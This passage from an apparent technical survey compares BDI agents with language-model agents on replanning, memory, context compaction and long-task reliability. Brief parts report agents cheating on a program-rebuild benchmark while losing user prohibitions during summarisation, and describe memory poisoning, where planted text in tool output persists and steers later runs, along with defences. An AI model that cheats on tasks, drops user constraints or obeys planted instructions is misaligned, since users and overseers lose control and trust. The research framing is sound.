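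When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, and the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold one. Schut and Wooldridge still judge the adaptive agent better because it made far fewer moves. But the score didn't penalize moves, so this advantage matters only where moving uses up a limited resource, such as a robot's battery.

The Tileworld rule also has no term for planning time, which is central to the theory. This may explain why the adaptive agent, oddly, became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge's own explanation is that more can change during a longer planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. The researchers also gave the agent the rates at which holes appear, so it didn't have to learn them.

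Cariani objects that the rule ignores the value of the holes and how close the new ones are. He also doubts that following it counts as reasoning about whether to reason, since the agent only compares two features of its surroundings. He proposes that an agent reconsider its plan whenever a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. The delivery robot could check for the front desk's urgent mark, which would work as long as the desk doesn't mark everything as urgent.

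### The same choice in language-model agents

A ReAct agent chooses again after every action, so it resembles the cautious agent. A plan-then-execute agent is more like the bold one, because it calls the model again only when the plan ends or something goes wrong.

The comparison between Tileworld agents and language-model agents is imperfect. When Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld agent deliberates, it always finds the nearest hole and the shortest way there, whereas a language model given the chance to reconsider may continue what it was doing or switch to a worse plan. Holes in Tileworld can also vanish while the agent plans, but most test environments for language-model agents don't change while the model is thinking, so extra thinking only uses more tokens.

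Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested how often a language model should write a new plan. Their starting point is much like Schut and Wooldridge's rule. The agent should plan if the expected improvement from a new plan is greater than its cost:

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C(tokens) + C(latency) + C(noise)

V is the reward the agent can expect if it follows the plan. The last term, which Schut and Wooldridge's rule doesn't have, is the harm done by erratic changes of plan. This harm grows as the agent plans more often, and is worse when the plans are poor.

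A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played two games, with 100 runs of each. One was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In the other, the agent searched a network but could see only the part near it. Different versions of the agent wrote a plan at every step, every two, four, eight or more steps, or never. In both games, the agent did best when it planned sometimes but not at every step. In the network game, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, which fits the idea that frequent planning makes behaviour unstable, though longer contexts may also have contributed. Tests with another model and another game showed the same overall pattern.

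Paglieri and colleagues describe ReAct as a strategy of always planning, but the agent they had plan at every step wrote a whole new plan each time. A ReAct thought can be a brief note and doesn't have to come before every action. The result is therefore stronger evidence against constant replanning than against the ReAct loop.

Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. So the researchers first trained a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,024 Crafter runs in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for the tokens used for plans. At each step the model could write a plan and an action or just an action.

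This agent did better than one trained the same way on the same actions without the plans. Without the first stage, however, the agent that could choose when to plan did worse than the one that never planned. The trained agent scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained larger model's 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens, though it had practiced this game. As judged by a language model, the trained agent completed 20% of its plans and appropriately replaced another 41%, up from 16% and 35% after the first stage alone. It also followed plans written by people, and with that help it collected diamonds, the game's final goal, which no agent did on its own.

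### How much a plan takes for granted

A plan can also commit an agent to guesses about things it hasn't seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling missing information. A conservative agent used only facts it had been told or had observed. It planned as far as the next unexplored room, looked around and planned again, much like a ReAct agent. An aggressive agent filled every gap with an assumption, planned all the way to the goal and replanned only when the environment rejected an action.

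In one test, the agent had to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms without knowing how they were connected. Some of the aggressive agents also received statistics about the layouts, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. The other test was a simplified version of the household game ALFWorld, in which an agent can use common sense to guess where objects are. Each agent either wrote its actions directly or described the problem in PDDL for a conventional planner to solve.

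Conservative and aggressive agents solved similar shares of the problems. In the coin game, the aggressive agents had many more failed attempts. With the statistics, they needed around 40% fewer calls to the model than the conservative agents, but only slightly fewer without the statistics. Results in the household game were broadly similar, except that among the agents that used PDDL, the aggressive ones failed less often.

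The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40% saving combines the effects of having better information and committing to a long plan. A conservative agent that used the statistics only to choose which room to explore next might have saved calls too.

The aggressive agents that used PDDL often wrote the statistics into their problem descriptions as facts, especially high-probability ones. Huang and colleagues see this as over-reliance on the statistics. But the agents had instructions to fill in missing facts, and a PDDL description of this kind can't easily express that something is probably true. The statistics were also accurate, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm false ones would do.

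For agents that wrote their own actions, it worked well to plan aggressively at first and switch to conservative planning after a set number of failures. This reduced failed attempts without adding many model calls. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning when the agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo mistakes, as on a familiar website, and conservative planning for work such as a laboratory procedure. They have not tested this advice outside the two games. A wrong guess about a corridor adds several minutes to the delivery robot's drive, so checking first is worthwhile if it takes only a quick message to the front desk.

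### Settling on an answer too early

Although a ReAct agent chooses a new action at every step, it may not stay open to new evidence. It may settle on one reading of a question early and base every later search on it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They had a ReAct agent based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer 100 HotpotQA questions, ten times each. They recorded the hidden states at every step and measured how similar they were across the ten runs of each question.

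When the hidden states were more alike at step 4, the runs varied less in length (correlation −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern on these questions, and so did the Llama model on a different set. But the similarity of the text the runs had retrieved was a better predictor (correlation −0.63), and once the researchers controlled for the full text, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. Much of the apparent settling may therefore come from reading the same articles. On the hard questions, the link between hidden states and variation in run length disappeared.

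The measure also doesn't distinguish good early decisions from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 on 21 questions that it usually got wrong with much the same answer each time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that agents commit too soon. Showing that would require finding a run in which the agent ignored evidence against its first interpretation.

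Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent more committed by adding an instruction at step 3 to settle on a strategy. The runs varied 28% less in length than runs with neutral text of the same length added, and 15% less than the ordinary agent's runs, though the 15% reduction was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction made this agent somewhat more consistent at best, and there was no sign that it improved accuracy, which was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it.

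### Repairing, replanning or giving up

An agent that decides to reconsider still has to choose what to do with the old plan. At the barrier, the robot could replace one step and keep the rest, make a new plan from scratch, or give up and tell the front desk. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, worked out when each is best in a mathematical model. The values of the three options are

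Repair: V − Δ − c(repair) − σ·D(repair)

Replan: V − c(replan) − σ·D(replan)

Abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available, and Δ is how much less the repaired plan is worth. Each c measures the resources needed to make the change, and each D is the number of actions that it changes. σ is the penalty per changed action, which represents the trouble caused to other people or agents who rely on the plan. W is the value of giving up, which includes handing the problem to a person.

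Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 20. Replanning subtracts 1 from that value and changes eight actions. Repair also subtracts 1, but it changes only two actions and produces a plan worth 3 less than the new one. If nobody else relies on the plan, σ is 0, so replanning is worth 19 and repair is worth 16. If σ is 1, each changed action subtracts another 1, so replanning is worth 11 and repair is worth 14. The two are equal when σ is 0.5. When σ is higher, the agent should repair the plan, even though the repaired plan is worse than a new one. It should abandon the goal if W is higher than both values.

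Under Tewari's assumptions, repair becomes less valuable as more of the plan is damaged, while the value of replanning stays the same. The agent should therefore repair the plan when the damage is below a threshold, and either replan or give up when it is above. If σ is high enough, repair can beat replanning at any level of damage.

One broken step can affect all the steps that depend on it. If a plan has n steps and R pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly, then a randomly chosen broken step forces the agent to recheck an average of

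1 + R/n

steps, including itself. The earlier plan for weighing three parcels has five steps and seven such pairs, so the average is 2.4. If its five steps formed a single chain, the average would be 3. These figures are upper limits, because a substitute may have the same effect as the broken step. Driving west instead of east still brings the robot to room 12, so it doesn't have to change the handover.

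Tewari concludes that an agent with a worthwhile goal should replan after every disturbance if replanning takes almost no effort and nobody else relies on the plan. He warns that as language models make planning easier, agents will keep discarding plans that people have approved, unless designers penalize them for the changes.

This conclusion assumes that replanning always finds the best available plan. An extended version of Tewari's model allows replanning to fail, but the conclusion comes from the version in which it never does. Paglieri and colleagues' agent did worse when it replanned at every step, although the games did not advance while it planned and nobody else relied on its plans. An agent that plans imperfectly therefore has a reason to keep a plan that works, even without time pressure or others relying on the plan.

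Tewari proves his results mathematically and checks them by computer. He ran no experiments with agents, but he compares his model with published results. In a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents by Yuan and colleagues, agents that repaired an itinerary after a disruption kept 86% to 92% of it, compared with 57% to 65% for agents that replanned. One kind of repair succeeded at least as often as full replanning, except when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest language model did the replanning. These results are consistent with the idea of a threshold, although Tewari didn't fit his model to the data.

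The model also covers plans that go wrong repeatedly. If every revision takes some effort, the agent should tolerate small problems and keep a plan that it wouldn't choose if it were starting afresh. Each repair may also make the plan slightly harder to work with, which Tewari calls patch debt. Once this debt outweighs the benefit of repair, the agent should plan again from scratch.

Finding out how bad the damage is also takes effort, so it is worth doing only if the answer could change the decision. When the front desk reports an unspecified problem in the east corridor, the robot should ask for details if it could still get through despite a minor problem. It has no reason to ask if it would take the west corridor anyway.

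## Memory: what the agent knows and keeps

Suppose the delivery robot keeps working after handing over the parcel. At 15:20 the front desk announces that the east corridor is open again, and at 15:30 it requests another delivery to room 12. Whether the robot takes the shorter route depends on what happened to the 14:40 closure message in its memory.

### One changed fact in two kinds of memory

A BDI agent's belief base stores each fact separately, so a plan can look it up, change it or delete it. According to Jason's documentation, the interpreter also labels every belief with its source, which may be perception, another agent or a "mental note" that the agent wrote to itself. The robot therefore stores the closure as `closed(east)[source(desk)]`, and this plan deletes it when the desk reports that the corridor is open:

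```
@reopened +open(east)[source(desk)] : true
             <- -closed(east)[source(desk)].
```

A ReAct agent has no separate store of facts. If the harness keeps using the same context, it adds each new message at the end and leaves the earlier text in place.

| Time | BDI belief base | ReAct context |
|---|---|---|
| 14:40 | `closed(east)` | Message: the east corridor is closed. |
| 14:42 | `closed(east)` | The line above, plus a thought: I can't get through here, so I'll go west. |
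| 15:20 | `open(east)` | Both lines above, plus a message: the east corridor is open again. |

At 15:30 the BDI robot finds that `not closed(east)` is true and takes the east corridor. The language model has to infer that the last of three statements replaces the other two.

The model has an advantage here too, because nobody had to write a rule that "open" cancels "closed". It would probably also respond correctly to a message that the builders have packed up and left. Without the `@reopened` plan, the BDI robot would believe both `closed(east)` and `open(east)`, and it would keep going west. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of theories of belief change, distinguishes expansion (adding a belief), contraction (removing one) and revision (adding one and removing whatever conflicts with it). Jason provides expansion and contraction as basic operations but leaves most of revision to the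 programmer, who can write plans like `@reopened` or, as *Stream-based perception for cognitive agents in mobile ecosystems* (2024) describes, label beliefs with an expiry time.

### Outdated statements beside current ones

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models give an old value after an update. In one test, each prompt gave an item 256 old values before its current one. GPT-4o answered with an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when allowed a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. These results supersede part of *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), which found that accuracy fell towards zero as updates accumulated and that telling models to ignore old values barely helped.

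Newer models still fail when each update depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds between 16 slots, with some operations cancelled or confined to a test area. The model had to name the item in one slot at the end. From the full log, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and reached the output limit before answering another nine. When the prompt instead listed the slots' current contents, both models answered all 40 correctly.

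A belief base resembles that list, because the agent updates it as each event arrives and doesn't have to work out the current state from past events. But the researchers' program produced the list, just as a BDI programmer has to supply the rules for updating beliefs. The models also had no tools, and an agent that can run code could write a short program to replay the log.

A model that answers with an old value may still encode the current one in its hidden states. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these states, to identify the current value. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, had shifted towards the old values. Moving a reminder of an old value closer to the question raised Qwen's rate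 of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the reminder described the value as out of date. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position. A ReAct agent can create such reminders itself, because each thought that mentions the closed corridor adds another copy of the old fact to the context.

### Why the trajectory becomes a problem

Each step adds a thought, an action and an observation to the context, and the model rereads the whole context at each call. The formula used earlier to compare ReAct with plan-then-execute puts the total read over n steps at (n + 1)p + s·n(n + 1)/2 tokens, where p is the length of the starting context and s is the number of tokens each step adds. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With p = 5,000 and s = 1,000, the model reads 315,000 tokens over 20 steps and 21.1 million over 200 steps, 67 times as many. If the harness capped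 the context at 25,000 tokens, the model would read at most about 5 million tokens over the 200 steps, plus any tokens used in shortening the context.

Providers can reuse their computations on earlier text, but producing new text after a long context still costs more. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on rented hardware and found that each new token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

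Models also use long contexts unevenly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's overall score across the full range was 24.3% lower than its score on inputs up to 128,000 tokens. The loss was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. It also varied by ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding information fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but it still scored 98.3 for learning from examples in its context. Part of the average loss comes from missing text, because the researchers cut the middle out of any input that didn't fit a model's context window.

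The decline can start well below 128,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, although one model lost nothing. Irrelevant or confusing text is only part of the cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models did worse on longer inputs even when they could find all the relevant information and the researchers had removed the distractions.

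Distractions do further harm, especially when they are spread out. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models had to find a sorted sequence in a long list of words. Scattering almost-sorted sequences through the list cut the accuracy of all three models from at least 43% to 2% or less. When the same almost-sorted sequences were near the sorted one, accuracy returned to its original level or rose above it. A long trajectory probably resembles the scattered case, because similar search results and several versions of the same file appear many steps apart.

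### Summarising old context

The most common remedy is compaction, which replaces old context with a summary:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context until they reach a threshold.
2. It asks the model to summarise the work so far.
3. It starts a fresh context with the summary and, in some harnesses, the original task.
4. The agent continues from there.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session. Some loss is unavoidable because two different histories can lead to the same summary, which *KVMem* (2026) writes as C(H₁) = C(H₂) with H₁ ≠ H₂. For instance, "one of the two corridors was open" fits two histories, and a robot with only this summary can't tell which corridor to take. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found with four models that the length of the summary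 hardly depends on the length of the input, so longer histories lose more detail.

Belcak and colleagues measured how this affects an agent's work. They kept the model and the ReAct loop the same and changed only the memory. One version kept the full history, another summarised it when it reached a threshold, and the third summarised it after every action. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

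| Model and test | Full history | Summary at the best threshold | Summary after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 88.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

The middle column overstates how well compaction works because it shows only the best of four thresholds. Across all thresholds and six tests, including web research and customer service, summarising changed the score by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude and −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. With a summary after every action, the longest context in a typical run was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. So the agents didn't need to keep most of the trajectory in context for these tasks.

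In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and had another model shorten the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the shortened version. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

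This test is harsher in two ways. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, so a tenth of one is only a few hundred tokens. The agent could also take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so it had none to spare for looking anything up again. Belcak and colleagues didn't tie the number of actions to an earlier run.

The results also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. When Chen and colleagues interrupted web searches later in the run, the success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, because the evidence was only in the history. For coding tasks, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the edited files were still there. Three-quarters of the way through a coding task, an agent with no history or summary succeeded 71.9% of the time if it had the edited files, but 15.6% of the time if it started from the original files.

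Bad summaries led to two kinds of failure. When a summary omitted something, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop early with a wrong answer.

### Which instructions disappear

An agent can lose the rules for a task during compaction and still finish the task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied this by having agents rebuild a program that they could run but not read. The task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness prompted the model to preserve constraints. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule doesn't come back. GPT-5.3-Codex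 omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions with 269 user instructions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without the prohibitions. The agent can learn from files what it is building, but usually not what the user told it to avoid.

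Their results don't show that lost rules cause cheating, because the agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction. A harness can partly prevent the loss of rules by repeating the original task after each summary, as Belcak and colleagues' harness did. This keeps the rules in the first message, but the harness would have to store any rules the user adds later separately.

### Notes, logs and retrieval

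An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. It loses whatever it doesn't write down, and it has to remember that the file exists. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared plain ReAct with ReAct plus a scratchpad for ten models on long tasks. With plain ReAct, the models' scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.90. The scratchpad helped none of them. The paper counts six models as harmed, but two of these lost only 0.03, a loss it counts as neutral for another model. The clearest drops were for Kimi K2.5, from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B, from 0.71 to 0.58. Keeping notes takes steps and attention, which may outweigh the benefit when the context already holds the same information.

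Saving the whole history avoids guessing what will matter. Salle and colleagues had the harness write the full context to a file before each compaction and mention the file in the summary. No model did better with the file than with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. *PRO-LONG* (2026) had more success with a complete, structured log that the agent searched with code. Several leading models gained an average of 18 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out by exploring. In such games the history contains the evidence about the rules, whereas in Salle and colleagues' tests the agent could recover most of what it needed from its own files.

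A larger store needs a way to choose what to bring back. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation of a small town by Park and colleagues, ranked an agent's memories by adding three scores, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The agent scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance, and puts the highest-scoring memories into its context. Recency falls as time passes since the agent last retrieved the memory. A language model rates importance when the agent stores the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation.

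If the model rated a closed corridor as more important than an open one, the delivery robot's memory of the closure might score 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.3 and its memory of the reopening 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.1 (the numbers are invented). If only one memory fits, the robot retrieves the outdated one. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a fixed importance score reflects how striking a memory is in general rather than how useful it is for the question at hand.

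In MemGPT, also from 2023, Packer and colleagues borrowed an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. They treated the context window as the memory and an outside store as the disk. When the context is nearly full, the harness warns the model, which can save important facts before the harness moves the oldest messages to the outside store. The model can later call a search function to retrieve those messages, but it has to do so when they are needed and use search terms that match their text.

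### Lessons and skills

An agent can also keep lessons from one attempt to the next. In *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes a short lesson after a failed attempt and reads it on the next one. LATS uses the same kind of note. The lesson replaces the details of the run with one explanation, which may be wrong. If the robot concludes that it failed because it left too late, when the corridor was actually closed, it will leave earlier next time and meet the same barrier. The method also needs a reliable sign of failure and a chance to try again.

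Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved the code whenever it managed a new job, such as making a tool. It stored a description with the code and retrieved it for similar jobs later. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) notes that such skills let an agent carry out a familiar procedure without slow reasoning. A saved skill doesn't include the circumstances in which it worked unless its description records them, whereas a BDI plan records them in its precondition. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) argues that language agents should keep at least some of their procedures in an explicit form that people can inspect and change.

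*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which introduced the CoALA framework, sorts these stores into four kinds of memory. The table applies the four kinds to both designs.

| Memory | What it holds | BDI agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | What the agent is using now | Current beliefs, event queue and intention stacks | Text in the context window |
| Episodic | Past experiences | None by default, though a plan can record events as beliefs | Saved trajectories and lessons from failed attempts |
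| Semantic | General facts about the world | Facts that the programmer supplies, such as a map | Facts learned in training, documents and notes |
| Procedural | How to do things | Plan library and interpreter | The model's weights, the harness code and stored skills |

The largest difference is in the last row. An operator can read a BDI agent's plans one by one, but much of a language model's procedural knowledge is in its weights, where nobody can look up or delete an individual procedure. According to the framework, letting an agent write new procedures is much riskier than letting it store facts or experiences, because they can introduce bugs or undermine what the designers intended.

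### False and planted memories

Neither design guarantees that a memory is true. Rao and Georgeff require only that beliefs describe the likely state of the world, since sensors can be inaccurate and assumptions can fail. Suppose a visitor wrongly tells the robot that the west corridor has closed permanently. A BDI robot that accepts the message stores `closed(west)[source(visitor)]` and avoids the corridor on every trip until something deletes the belief. The belief affects only the plans that mention it, and an operator can find those by searching the plan library. The programmer can also have the robot ignore messages about corridors from anyone but the front desk.

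But the source label can get lost. Under the rules for AgentSpeak in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), any belief that a plan adds gets the label `self`. If a plan copies the visitor's claim into a new belief, the copy looks like the robot's own note.

Language-model agents lose track of sources more easily, because a note can leave out where its information came from. A summary may shorten "A visitor said the west corridor is closed" to "the west corridor is closed", and the agent will read it as fact on its next run. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that such errors can't be detected from the summary alone.

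Someone may also plant a false memory. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can save untrusted text from a tool or document to memory, where it can persist across sessions and change later behaviour. Planted text may contain instructions as well as false facts, and the model reads both in the same context as its own notes. The person who planted the text doesn't need access to the later runs.

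The survey calls for research on three defences: rules about what an agent may write to memory, records of where each item came from, and ways to check an item later. Deleting the original note may not remove the claim, because the agent may have repeated it in other notes or built it into a skill. If the harness keeps a full log of what each run read and wrote, an operator can trace the copies and the deliveries they affected.

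## Why long runs fail: accumulating errors and drifting goals

An outdated memory, a misread observation or a badly formed command can spoil a step. An agent may finish a short task without any such mistake, but it will probably make some on a long one. Success on a long task therefore depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how many it repairs, and whether it is still pursuing the right goal at the end.

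### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one mistake ruins the run. The run succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 200, P is about 13%. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error. This raises the effective p to 0.999 and P to about 82%.

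Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If steps succeed independently and any failed step fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. The second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

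Real runs break the assumptions behind this formula. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a wrong turn that delays the delivery robot by a few minutes, while others, such as giving the parcel to the wrong person, make the task fail. A mistake that produces an error message is also easier to repair than one that looks like success. The error rate may also change as the context grows during the run.

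Mistakes also cluster, because some tasks suit an agent better than others. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its 200-step tasks and makes one on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 51% of the tasks, compared with 13% if every step had the same 1% chance of a mistake. An average error rate therefore isn't enough to predict how often long runs succeed.

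### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents' success on whole tasks instead of single steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR times skilled people and uses the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

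Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. Tasks that can be split into independent pieces don't count as long. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The simple formula leaves out this clustering.

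In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May even the larger set was too easy for the leading models, and measurements above 16 hours were unreliable (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

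The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from results on 228 tasks that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

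### Long tasks without BDI structure

These results show that language-model agents can sustain long tasks without explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. METR chooses from harnesses that include ReAct and Codex, neither of which needs a BDI interpreter or a plan library. Some harnesses add a to-do list, which partly serves the purpose of stored intentions.

Such structure may still make agents more reliable. METR's results don't include a BDI agent, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for air traffic control. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff also asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful.

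Two other comparisons suggest that horizons are shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Neither tested whether BDI structure would have closed the gap.

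### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with task length. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that hasn't failed yet, with minutes measured by how long a person would need for the work. If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

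S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the earlier formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would have a 2.5% risk of failure in each hour of human work.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at twelve hours, whereas a constant hazard would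 give 6%.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

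The choice of curve matters most when a user needs high reliability. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time if k = 1, but only tasks of 84 seconds if k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits slightly better than this one, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. We can't tell from the data which is right, because measuring such high reliability would take many more short tasks.

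A falling curve of this kind may not mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, either. In an invented example, an agent has a 10% risk of failure per hour on half its tasks and 50% on the rest.

| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
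| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |

The risk of failure can appear to fall on longer tasks even if it stays constant within each task, because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the declining curves are compatible with a constant hazard and even with a rising one. Another 2026 analysis, which Zhao cites, allowed for differences in difficulty and estimated k above 1, which means a rising hazard.

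Repeated runs of each task can narrow down the answer, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task with the same content. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 pairs, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points.

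So the same steps became harder when they were part of a longer task. Errors also came faster in the second half of Qwen's runs. The share of 48-step runs with no mistakes was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been at a steady error rate. In a later experiment, most of the extra difficulty in the first half came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. These models wrote all their answers in one reply, without tools, so the size of the effect may differ in an agent loop.

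### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

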